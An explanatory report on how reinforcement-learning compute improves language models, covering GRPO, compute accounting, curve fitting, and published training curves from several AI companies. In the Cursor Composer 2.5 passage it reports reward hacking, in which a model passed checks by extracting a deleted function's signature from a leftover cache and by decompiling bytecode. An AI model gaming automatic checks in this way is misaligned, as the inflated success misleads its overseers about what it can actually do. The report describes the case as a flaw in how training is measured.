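# Returns to additional reinforcement-learning compute and rollouts in language models

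## How reinforcement learning uses compute in a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly human text. An optimizer improves these predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the result is called a base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Both stages take a great deal of computation, or compute. AI companies have steeply increased the compute they devote to RL, and researchers disagree about how much the next increase will improve models' capabilities.

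### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, each running from the prompt through the reasoning to a final answer. Rollouts on the same prompt differ because the model samples each token at random from a probability distribution. A checker then gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is called verifiable if a program can do the checking, by comparing answers or running code against tests.

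To turn rewards into parameter changes, many researchers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group of rollouts on one prompt from each rollout's own reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, the parameter update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward that each rollout is measured against. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the compute needed to train that network.

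If the model produces 8 rollouts and 2 are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so training makes the two correct rollouts more probable and the six wrong ones somewhat less probable. The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which scales the advantages to about +1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a mistake in a correct rollout as much as the step that solved the problem.

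| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none present |

Compute is wasted in the top and bottom rows. If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such a group degenerate and note that it still uses its full allotment of generation compute. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), add a penalty that pulls the model back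 toward a reference copy of itself. That penalty still applies in a degenerate group, but it carries no information about the task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a prompt with no correct rollouts also contributes nothing under several methods related to GRPO.

How often this happens depends on the success rate. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of eight is uniform with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) examines a small model on grade-school mathematics. With one prompt, the model was right 0.08% of the time, so 99.4% of groups would be entirely wrong. A differently worded prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups would provide a training signal. By the same formula, under 1% of groups are uniform at a success rate of 50%, and 66% are uniform at 95%. These figures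 slightly understate the share of uniform groups in real training because they treat all questions as equally hard. A mixture of easy and hard questions produces more uniform groups at the same average success rate. The formula also gives a reason to expect weaker returns from a fixed set of tasks as the model improves, because it always solves more of them. Even an informative group provides only one right-or-wrong verdict per rollout, however long the rollout was.

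DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this procedure on a large scale to train the model R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, some tens of thousands of tokens long. The model's pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

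Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt does. For a question the model gets right a quarter of the time, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. RL can raise pass@1 a lot while barely changing pass@k for large k, by making a model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

### Where the compute goes

Researchers measure compute in FLOPs or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most of this arithmetic. The two units can give quite different impressions of how much compute the same training run used.

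In a model with N parameters, processing one token takes about 2N FLOP. Training on that token takes about 6N, with 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts 8N per rollout token in RL, 2N to generate it and 6N to train on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds another 2N for running the reference copy, for a total of 10N. Pretraining takes 6N per token, so a token of RL takes only a third to two thirds more arithmetic. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a rollout of 2,000 tokens takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP at the 8N rate, and a group of eight takes about 9 × 10¹⁴.

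Generation makes up a quarter of the FLOP in the 8N count, but it usually takes a much larger share of the time. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which it took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. In their own smaller tests it took 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning. Generation is slow because a model must write its tokens in sequence, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it does so. According to *SortedRL* (2026), the speed of that memory is the main limit on generation. Training is less affected because it can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. Rollouts also vary in length, and in the simplest set-up the whole step waits for the slowest ones. And since each update changes the model, it must keep producing fresh rollouts, whereas pretraining uses text that already exists. A typical run in *The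 Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 80 GPUs, with 64 only for generation and 16 for training. The time not spent on generation or training goes to checking the answers and copying the new parameters to the generating chips.

Graphs of RL compute can measure different things on the horizontal axis, so the axis is worth checking. *Planner-R1* (2025) estimates FLOP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, by the fraction of that speed in use and the time spent, but it counts only parameter updates, not generation. Shen and colleagues prefer FLOP to clock time because time depends on both the learning method and the quality of the engineering. That is a fair reason when studying how models learn, but GPU-hours reflect the financial cost more closely. Better generation software can reduce GPU-hours without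 changing the number of rollouts.

A finished model also uses compute to answer queries, for example on longer reasoning or on several attempts at one question. This inference compute recurs with every query, while pretraining and RL happen once per model. All three can raise the same score. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, with no further training, when Guo and colleagues drew several answers to each question and took the most common one. Khatri and colleagues put that model's RL compute at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

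The effects of RL compute and inference compute are hard to separate. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during RL, so by the end of training the model also used more inference compute per question. Some of the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% came from learning to reason for longer, and comparing scores without accounting for length attributes the whole rise to RL compute.

### What "returns" means

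The returns to RL compute are the gain in a specified score when RL compute grows by a specified factor, usually ten, while the base model, tasks, training method and inference budget stay the same. The score is often pass@1 on held-out tasks, which come from the same source as the training tasks but are not used in training.

The simplest pattern is a log-linear gain, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The curve is a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis (1, 10, 100, 1,000). If each tenfold increase adds 15 points, a doubling adds 15 × log₁₀ 2, or about 4.5 points, and a hundredfold increase adds 30. These returns are constant per tenfold increase but diminish per unit of compute. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 more units and adds 15 points, while going from 10 to 100 takes 90 more units for the same gain. The per-tenfold measure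 is more useful here because nearly every curve in this field flattens per unit of compute, and the disagreement is over whether the next tenfold increase will add as much as the last.

Pretraining researchers mostly track loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and loss tends to follow a power law. Each tenfold increase in training removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above a floor that no amount of training gets below. Shen and colleagues quote an exponent of about 0.28 for the effect of more training text, taken from earlier work on language, which means that ten times the text cuts the part of the loss due to limited data by nearly half. A sigmoid, which Khatri and colleagues fit to RL runs, is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The invented numbers below compare the three shapes.

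| Compute | Loss, power law | Accuracy, log-linear | Accuracy, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.50 | 20% | 20.6% |
| 10× | 2.00 | 35% | 25.5% |
| 100× | 1.75 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1,000× | 1.63 | 65% | 74.5% |
| 10,000× | 1.56 | 80% | 79.4% |

A log-linear trend over a modest range is weak evidence about what happens beyond it. Between 10× and 1,000×, accuracy on the sigmoid rises by 24.5 points with each tenfold increase. Extending that trend predicts 99% accuracy at 10,000×, but the sigmoid gives 79.4%. Shen and colleagues use calculus to make the same point, that a log-linear fit is the local approximation to a sigmoid that has not yet levelled off. They used a log-linear fit because most of their runs were too short to show a plateau.

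Two curves can also differ in level or in slope. A change of level shifts the whole curve sideways, so that every score takes, say, half the compute it did before. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures improvements as the factor by which a new training method reduces the compute needed to match an old one, and allows for methods whose factor changes with scale. On a line that climbs 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, halving the required compute adds 4.5 points at every budget without changing the gain from the next tenfold increase. A change of slope alters that gain. If one method starts at 40% and gains 15 points per tenfold increase, and another starts at 30% and gains 20, the first leads until they tie at 70% after a hundredfold increase. The second leads beyond that, so small experiments can favor the method that does worse at larger budgets.

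### Why a test score has to flatten

Accuracy on a fixed test cannot exceed 100%, so a log-linear gain must eventually end, even if the model's underlying ability keeps improving. For example, a model that starts at 40% and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute would reach 100% after four increases, and a fifth could not raise its score.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model a test score as a sigmoid function of the gap between an AI system's capability and the test's difficulty. Both are measured on the same scale, and capability has no upper limit. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. With the steepness set to 1, a system one unit above the test's difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, three units 95% and four units 98%. Each one-unit rise in capability therefore adds less to the score, from 23 points for the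 first unit to 3 for the fourth. Scores also flatten at the bottom of the scale, where a weak model and a much better one can both score zero on a very hard test. The researchers acknowledge that a single capability number is a simplification, since some models are better at code and others at images, but it is enough to show how a steady rise in ability can look like a stall in test scores.

The choice of measure matters in the same way for pretraining. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a sigmoid function of loss. Under this fit, as loss falls smoothly, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off.

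*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a test saturated once its scores no longer separate better models from worse ones. A flat curve on a saturated test does not show whether RL has stopped working, so a harder test is needed to find out. The highest achievable score may be slightly under 100%, because some questions have faulty answer keys. But this limit cannot explain a curve that levels off at 60% on sound questions. In that case, the cause must be the model, the training method, or a jump in difficulty between the tasks the model already solves and those that remain.

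## Training curves published by AI companies

Most of what AI companies have published about returns to RL compute is in launch announcements, as charts that plot a benchmark score against some measure of training. The charts cover larger training runs than most outside researchers can afford. They also advertise a product, and they usually lack the numbers needed to calculate a return.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

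In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has two scatter plots showing that o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rises with RL compute and with the compute o1 uses to reason before answering. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord judged that each plot covers almost exactly two tenfold increases in compute, and he read accuracy in the RL plot as rising from about 33% to 66%. That is 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase, which Ord notes is half the slope of the other plot.

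OpenAI did not state how long o1 reasoned at each point on the training curve. Its headline AIME score for o1 was 74%, about eight points above the top of the curve by Ord's reading. The difference may come from longer reasoning, since OpenAI measured that score at the maximum thinking setting, or from a later version of the model. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, then inference compute also contributed to the rise in scores along the curve.

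o1's successor, o3, followed in April 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. OpenAI showed the training curve in the launch livestream but did not explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* infers that the axis shows RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% on AIME with about 10,000 times less compute than the final o3. A model with that little total compute, including pretraining, would probably have done very badly on the exam.

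Ord reads the o3 chart as a rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, the first three from versions of o1 and the last from o3. The average gain is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the figure from the first chart, although the two charts use different versions of AIME. This chart covers the widest range of RL compute of any the companies published. Its last stretch is harder to interpret because o3 was a new model and OpenAI had also raised inference compute tenfold. Another tenfold increase at the average rate would take the score from 88% to 103.5%, which is impossible, so the curve had to flatten soon after o3 regardless of changes in the model's ability.

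### xAI's Grok 4

xAI ran RL on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes this training as "at pretraining scale" and reports smooth gains while using more than ten times as much compute as before. Its chart plots pass@1 on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, against an axis labelled "Compute", with separate results for the model with and without tools. The exam left much more room for improvement than AIME, since even Grok 4 Heavy, a version that considers several lines of reasoning in parallel, scored only 50.7% on the same questions.

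xAI also showed a chart of RL compute beside pretraining compute in its launch video, and Ord takes it to suggest that the two had become equal. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. The trade publication R&D World quotes Musk saying that training as a whole grew tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. These statements are difficult to reconcile. If pretraining stayed the same size and RL grew from a tenth of it to match it, total compute went from 1.1 units to 2, a factor of 1.8. Musk may have had only the RL stage in mind, or Grok 4's pretraining may have been larger too.

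The unit is also unclear, and RL's share could differ between GPU time and FLOP. If chips performed a third as many operations per hour during RL as during pretraining, RL could account for half the GPU time but only a quarter of the FLOP.

Comparisons between Grok 3 and Grok 4 have a further problem, since xAI says new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient. On a log-linear curve, a sixfold efficiency improvement produces 78% of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Anyone who plotted both models against raw compute would mistakenly attribute that improvement to the extra compute. The training data also expanded from mainly mathematics and code to many more subjects.

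### Anthropic's statement and Meta's plots

In the February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei*, Dwarkesh Patel said to Anthropic's chief executive that RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that RL was behaving just as pretraining had. He said that other companies had reported math contest scores that were log-linear in the length of training, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of RL tasks, "not just math contests."

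Amodei's claim covers more kinds of task than any of the charts but has the least evidence behind it. He gave no chart or numbers and did not say whether the models had trained on the tasks. He can see Anthropic's internal results, but he also runs a company whose finances depend on the trend continuing. He pointed out that GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and did much better. He expects RL to improve in the same way as companies add more kinds of task. If he is right, the mix of tasks could matter as much as the amount of compute. The companies' curves do not separate the two effects.

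Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) plots performance against RL compute, measured in training steps. Meta reports log-linear growth in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks. On a held-out set that it does not name, it reports smooth improvement but does not call it log-linear. The held-out result is more informative because a model can improve on its training tasks partly by memorizing them.

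Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. This is a fair inference, since a model that had settled on one approach per problem would gain little from 16 attempts. But the rise does not show that RL taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before. If the chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt rises from 1% to 3%, pass@16 rises from 15% to 39%, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

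The coding company Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) that its model came to solve most of its training problems, so the team selected and created harder ones during the run. When the tasks change in this way, the pass rate can stay flat while the model improves. Some of the successes were also spurious. In one case the model found a leftover Python type-checking cache and extracted from it the signature (the name and inputs) of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. An automatic check can count such solutions as successes, which raises the training curve even though the model hasn't solved the tasks as intended.

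### Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) gives much more detail about the training behind its curves. The model has about a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active per token. Microsoft AI started RL from a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces, and it describes sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps.

Microsoft AI plots pass@1 on AIME 2025 and on a hard subset of LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, for a training run that covered science, mathematics and competitive programming. It also plots a curve for a separate run on software engineering and tool use, measured on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real code repositories. The team removed exact and near copies of its benchmark questions from the science and programming data. The finished model combines these runs with a third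 one for helpfulness and safety. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6 and 73.5% on SWE-Bench Verified.

The science and programming curve combines several runs. Between runs, Microsoft AI trained a base model to imitate about a million reasoning traces from the RL run so far, then resumed RL from the result. Some restarts followed a sudden drop in the score, caused by a buildup of small numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them. Other restarts carried the progress over to a newer base model. Microsoft AI also improved its algorithms and infrastructure between the start and end of the curve. The later part of the curve therefore benefits from better pretraining and methods, and its slope overstates how much extra RL compute alone would have raised the score.

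The compute used per training step also changed. Microsoft AI first capped rollouts at 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the cap until it reached 128,000. It tried each problem with 16 rollouts and dropped the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them succeeded. The remaining problems each got a full group of 128 rollouts and went through a second, similar filter. Rejected rollouts use compute without adding a training step. As a model improves on a fixed set of problems, its success rate exceeds 80% on more of them, so more rollouts are discarded per step. Generating rollouts took most of the compute. In the largest job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips were used only for generation.

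| Model and date | Benchmark | Range | Measure of training | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | AIME | About two tenfold increases, as Ord reads it | Compute, no numbers | Public exam |
| o3, April 2025 | AIME, another version | About four tenfold increases, including o1 | Probably RL compute | Public exam |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Over ten times earlier compute | Compute, no unit | Public benchmark |
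| Anthropic's models, February 2026 | None named | None given | Length of training | "Wide variety of RL tasks" |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | None named | No figure in Meta's text | Steps | Training tasks and a held-out set |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench v6, SWE-Bench Verified | Many thousands of steps | Steps | Public benchmarks |

### RL's share of training compute

A tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to total training compute if RL is a tiny part of it, and a great deal if RL is half. Companies seldom publish the split, and outside estimates use different units. Khatri and colleagues give their 3.75% figure for R1-Zero in GPU-hours, while Epoch AI made estimates in FLOP for R1, DeepSeek's released reasoning model, and for two models from Nvidia and Microsoft. The highest figures are for Cursor's coding models. Digital Applied, a digital agency, reports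 that Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold for Composer 1.5 and used more compute after pretraining than was used to pretrain the base model. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by the education company DataCamp that about 85% of total compute came after pretraining, which would be 5.7 times the pretraining compute.

| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | What the figure counts |
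|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% | RL, in FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% | RL, in FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | RL, in GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | RL, in FLOP |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | RL, unit not stated |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | All post-training |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | All post-training, outside estimate |

The 20% figure for R1 is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that RL generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. R1-Zero's training settings imply about 5.3 million rollouts, so 2 trillion tokens would mean an average of nearly 380,000 tokens per rollout. Even the longest rollouts had only tens of thousands. If the average was 20,000, a generous guess, R1-Zero's RL took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of the 3 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI gives for pretraining. A 1% share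 of FLOP is also compatible with a 3.75% share of GPU-hours, because generation is slow. R1 went through more stages of training than R1-Zero, but the extra stages would have to be many times larger than R1-Zero's RL to bring the share to 20%.

The shares for the Nvidia and Microsoft models are low for a different reason. Before RL, both companies trained their models on reasoning examples written by other companies' models, R1 for Nvidia and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning then needed only 90 steps of RL. These figures show how little compute a developer needs to build on existing reasoning models, but they are of little use for estimating the compute needed to develop one from scratch. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and did some further pretraining as well as RL, so part of the 85% is not RL.

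Microsoft AI's settings for MAI-Thinking-1 allow a rough estimate of its RL compute. If the science run took 5,000 steps, each with the maximum of 12,000 rollouts, and the average rollout had 20,000 tokens, it would have used 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training the base model on 33.55 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so RL would be around 5% of that, not counting discarded rollouts or the other runs. The step count and average length are assumptions, and doubling either would double the share.

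These shares help explain why companies could extend their curves so quickly. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to scale this spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The early tenfold increases on the o1 and o3 charts probably also cost little. The charts give no direct evidence about returns once RL takes up most of a training budget.

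### What a straight line can hide

A long run covers less of a logarithmic axis than its step count suggests. The second half of an 8,000-step run only doubles the training, so at 15 points per tenfold increase it would add 4.5 points. That is less than one question on an AIME paper, which has 15 questions by OpenAI's count, each worth 6.7 points. Averaging over many attempts removes the luck in individual answers, but the shape of the curve still depends on a handful of questions. If a run stopped improving halfway through, the chart might look much the same. Comparisons across factors of a hundred or more, like those on the OpenAI charts, are much stronger evidence.

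Measuring training in steps can also make returns look better than they are. Suppose accuracy rises by 15 points with each tenfold increase in steps, and the average rollout steadily becomes 16 times longer, the factor by which Microsoft AI's cap grew, as a run goes from 100 steps to 10,000. Accuracy rises by 30 points, but compute increases about 1,600-fold, or 3.2 tenfold increases, so the gain per tenfold increase in compute is only 9.4 points. If rollout length grows as a power of the number of steps, accuracy follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of either steps or compute. Meta penalized long thinking when training Muse Spark, and on some tests the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then solved problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its reasoning again. Equal numbers of steps would correspond to quite different amounts of compute at different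 points in that run.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any benchmark other than AIME. Mathematics contests and programming problems are especially suited to RL because a program can check the answers, so steady gains on them may not carry over to work that is harder to grade. Runs of this size are too expensive to repeat many times, so a published curve usually shows a single attempt. The collapses reported by Microsoft AI suggest that results can vary widely between attempts, and companies have little reason to include failed runs in launch announcements.

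Even so, the curves show that RL kept producing gains over several tenfold increases in compute, with no visible plateau. The best evidence is the o1 and o3 charts, which have similar average slopes of 16.5 and 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Accuracy also reached 88% with more training, which would have been impossible if the method were levelling off at 60% or 70%. xAI, Meta and Microsoft also reported smooth gains, so the pattern is probably not unique to OpenAI, though their charts are much less useful for calculating a rate.

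A straight stretch of a training curve may be the middle of a sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues found that different training methods level off at different heights, so longer training cannot make up for a method's low ceiling. When a run flattens, a company can change the method, the tasks or the base model, and performance can start rising again. The rising parts of several sigmoids, joined end to end, can look like one log-linear trend even if each method had nearly stopped improving.

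## Experiments that fit saturating curves to reinforcement learning

Researchers can tell whether a straight stretch of a training curve is the middle of a sigmoid only if they keep the model, tasks and method fixed until the curve bends. Khatri and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, published a study of this kind in October 2025 that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They combined the methods that worked best into a training recipe called ScaleRL.

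### The equation

The study models the pass rate on held-out problems as

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R_C is the pass rate at C, and R_0 is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R_0 is the most that this training can add. C_mid is the compute at which half of that gain is reached, and the exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around C_mid.

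In an invented example with R_0 = 0.30, A = 0.61 and B = 2, the right-hand side is 0.31/2 when C equals C_mid, so the pass rate is 0.30 + 0.155 = 0.455.

| Compute (invented example) | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of C_mid | 6% | 0.318 |
| C_mid | 50% | 0.455 |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 0.592 |
| 16 × C_mid | 99.6% | 0.609 |

Quadrupling compute from the midpoint adds 13.7 points, and quadrupling it again adds 1.7.

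Rearranging the equation shows that the gain so far, divided by the gain still to come, equals (C/C_mid)^B. This ratio is 1/9 at 10% of the gain and 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase, so getting from 10% to 90% takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute. That is 9 times as much when B is 2, 81 times when B is 1, and about 6,600 times when B is 0.5. Two methods that differ only in B or C_mid level off at the same pass rate.

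### The training runs

The main model had 8 billion parameters. Before RL, the researchers trained it on about 32 billion tokens of reasoning traces, so it could already reason at length. For RL they used Polaris-53K, which has about 53,000 mathematics problems, and set aside 1,000 at random to measure progress. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 1,000 problems 16 times, and its average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

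Runs with more compute made more passes through the same training problems. ScaleRL also permanently dropped a problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%, since the model had little left to learn from it. A plateau in these runs could therefore come partly from running out of useful problems, and the study did not test whether adding new problems would have delayed the plateau.

The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems. The pass rate rose quickly and almost linearly in that period, and less stable methods often behaved erratically. For the stable runs, leaving out these early points made little difference to the result.

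Khatri and colleagues first tried individual changes to a baseline method in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and extended the runs that stayed stable. They then removed ScaleRL's components one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they varied the model, the output length and the mix of tasks, and trained the 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours.

### Predicting the second half of a run

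For the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later measurements closely followed the extended curve, which has a ceiling of 0.645. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, for 45,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the data up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the later measurements again followed the extended curve.

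These predictions were easier than the amounts of compute suggest. With the fitted values for the 8B run (B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours), the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 points, even if the curve started from a pass rate of zero. For Scout, the shares are 90% and 98%. The tests are good evidence that training stayed stable and that the curve flattened about where the sigmoid predicted. They are weaker evidence that an early part of the curve can predict a large rise.

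To estimate the error in the fitted ceiling, A, Khatri and colleagues repeated the 8B recipe three times. The ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, and they adopted a margin of ±0.02. A method with a fitted ceiling of 0.61 is therefore not clearly better than one with 0.595. The margin accounts for random variation between runs but not for the possibility that the sigmoid is the wrong shape.

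Another reasonable curve gave a very different ceiling. The power law commonly used for pretraining takes the form R_C = A − D/C^B here, where D is a constant. Fitted to the 8B run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gives a ceiling of 1.0, compared with 0.645 for the sigmoid. Starting the power-law fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowers its ceiling to 0.74, and fitting only the data from 30,000 to 60,000 gives about the same ceiling as the sigmoid. The sigmoid's estimate stayed between 0.645 and 0.655 over all the ranges the researchers tried. This is a good reason to prefer the sigmoid for this run, since the power law's estimate moved toward the sigmoid's as early data were excluded. The two equations become nearly identical far above the midpoint, so we would expect them to agree there.

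### What raises the ceiling

Changing the loss, the formula that turns advantages into parameter updates, greatly raised the baseline's ceiling. Because generation and training run at the same time, the model that generated a rollout is usually a few updates older than the model in training. The loss corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, excludes some tokens from the update when this ratio passes a limit. CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax used for its M1 model, caps the weight but keeps the token in the update. CISPO and a third loss, GSPO, both had much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling was also sensitive to its limit, first rising and then falling as the limit increased.

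Numerical precision had a similarly large effect. The small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model, which disrupted some of Microsoft AI's runs, also distort the ratio in the loss. Using 32-bit arithmetic for the model's last layer in both programs reduces the error. This fix raised the baseline's fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

These comparisons are less reliable than the long runs. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. A fit from 1,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours covers only about a 2.7-fold increase in compute, so a low fitted ceiling may partly reflect training that was about to break down.

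The later tests support that reading. Khatri and colleagues took the complete ScaleRL recipe and undid one component at a time. The ceiling stayed within the ±0.02 margin every time, including when they restored the DAPO loss or removed the precision fix. The full recipe seems to contain enough safeguards that losing any single one does little harm to the 8B model. On Scout, however, the precision fix still improved the results. The loss and the precision fix therefore raise the ceiling of a fragile method much more than that of a robust one.

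Longer outputs and a larger model raised the ceiling even with ScaleRL. The table gives the fitted values, and its last column is calculated from B.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Exponent (B) | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Compute growth from 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard output limit of about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 10× |
| 8B, limit of about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 10× |
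| 8B, larger batches, the 100,000 GPU-hour run | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 13× |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 14× |
| 8B trained on math and code, math score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 | 9× |
| The same run, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 56× |

A short experiment can favor the wrong method. The longer output limit, for example, raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. Assuming both curves start at a pass rate of 0.30, the run with longer outputs is about 7 points behind at 16,000 GPU-hours and takes the lead only at around 35,000. The larger batches also slowed early progress and raised the ceiling. As with R1-Zero, part of the benefit from longer outputs comes from inference compute.

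Scout surpassed the 8B model's performance with one sixth of the RL compute that model used, the largest improvement in the study. More training of the 8B model could not have matched it, because Scout's fitted ceiling is higher than that of every 8B run. The comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model, so it does not show that a larger model reaches a given score with less total compute.

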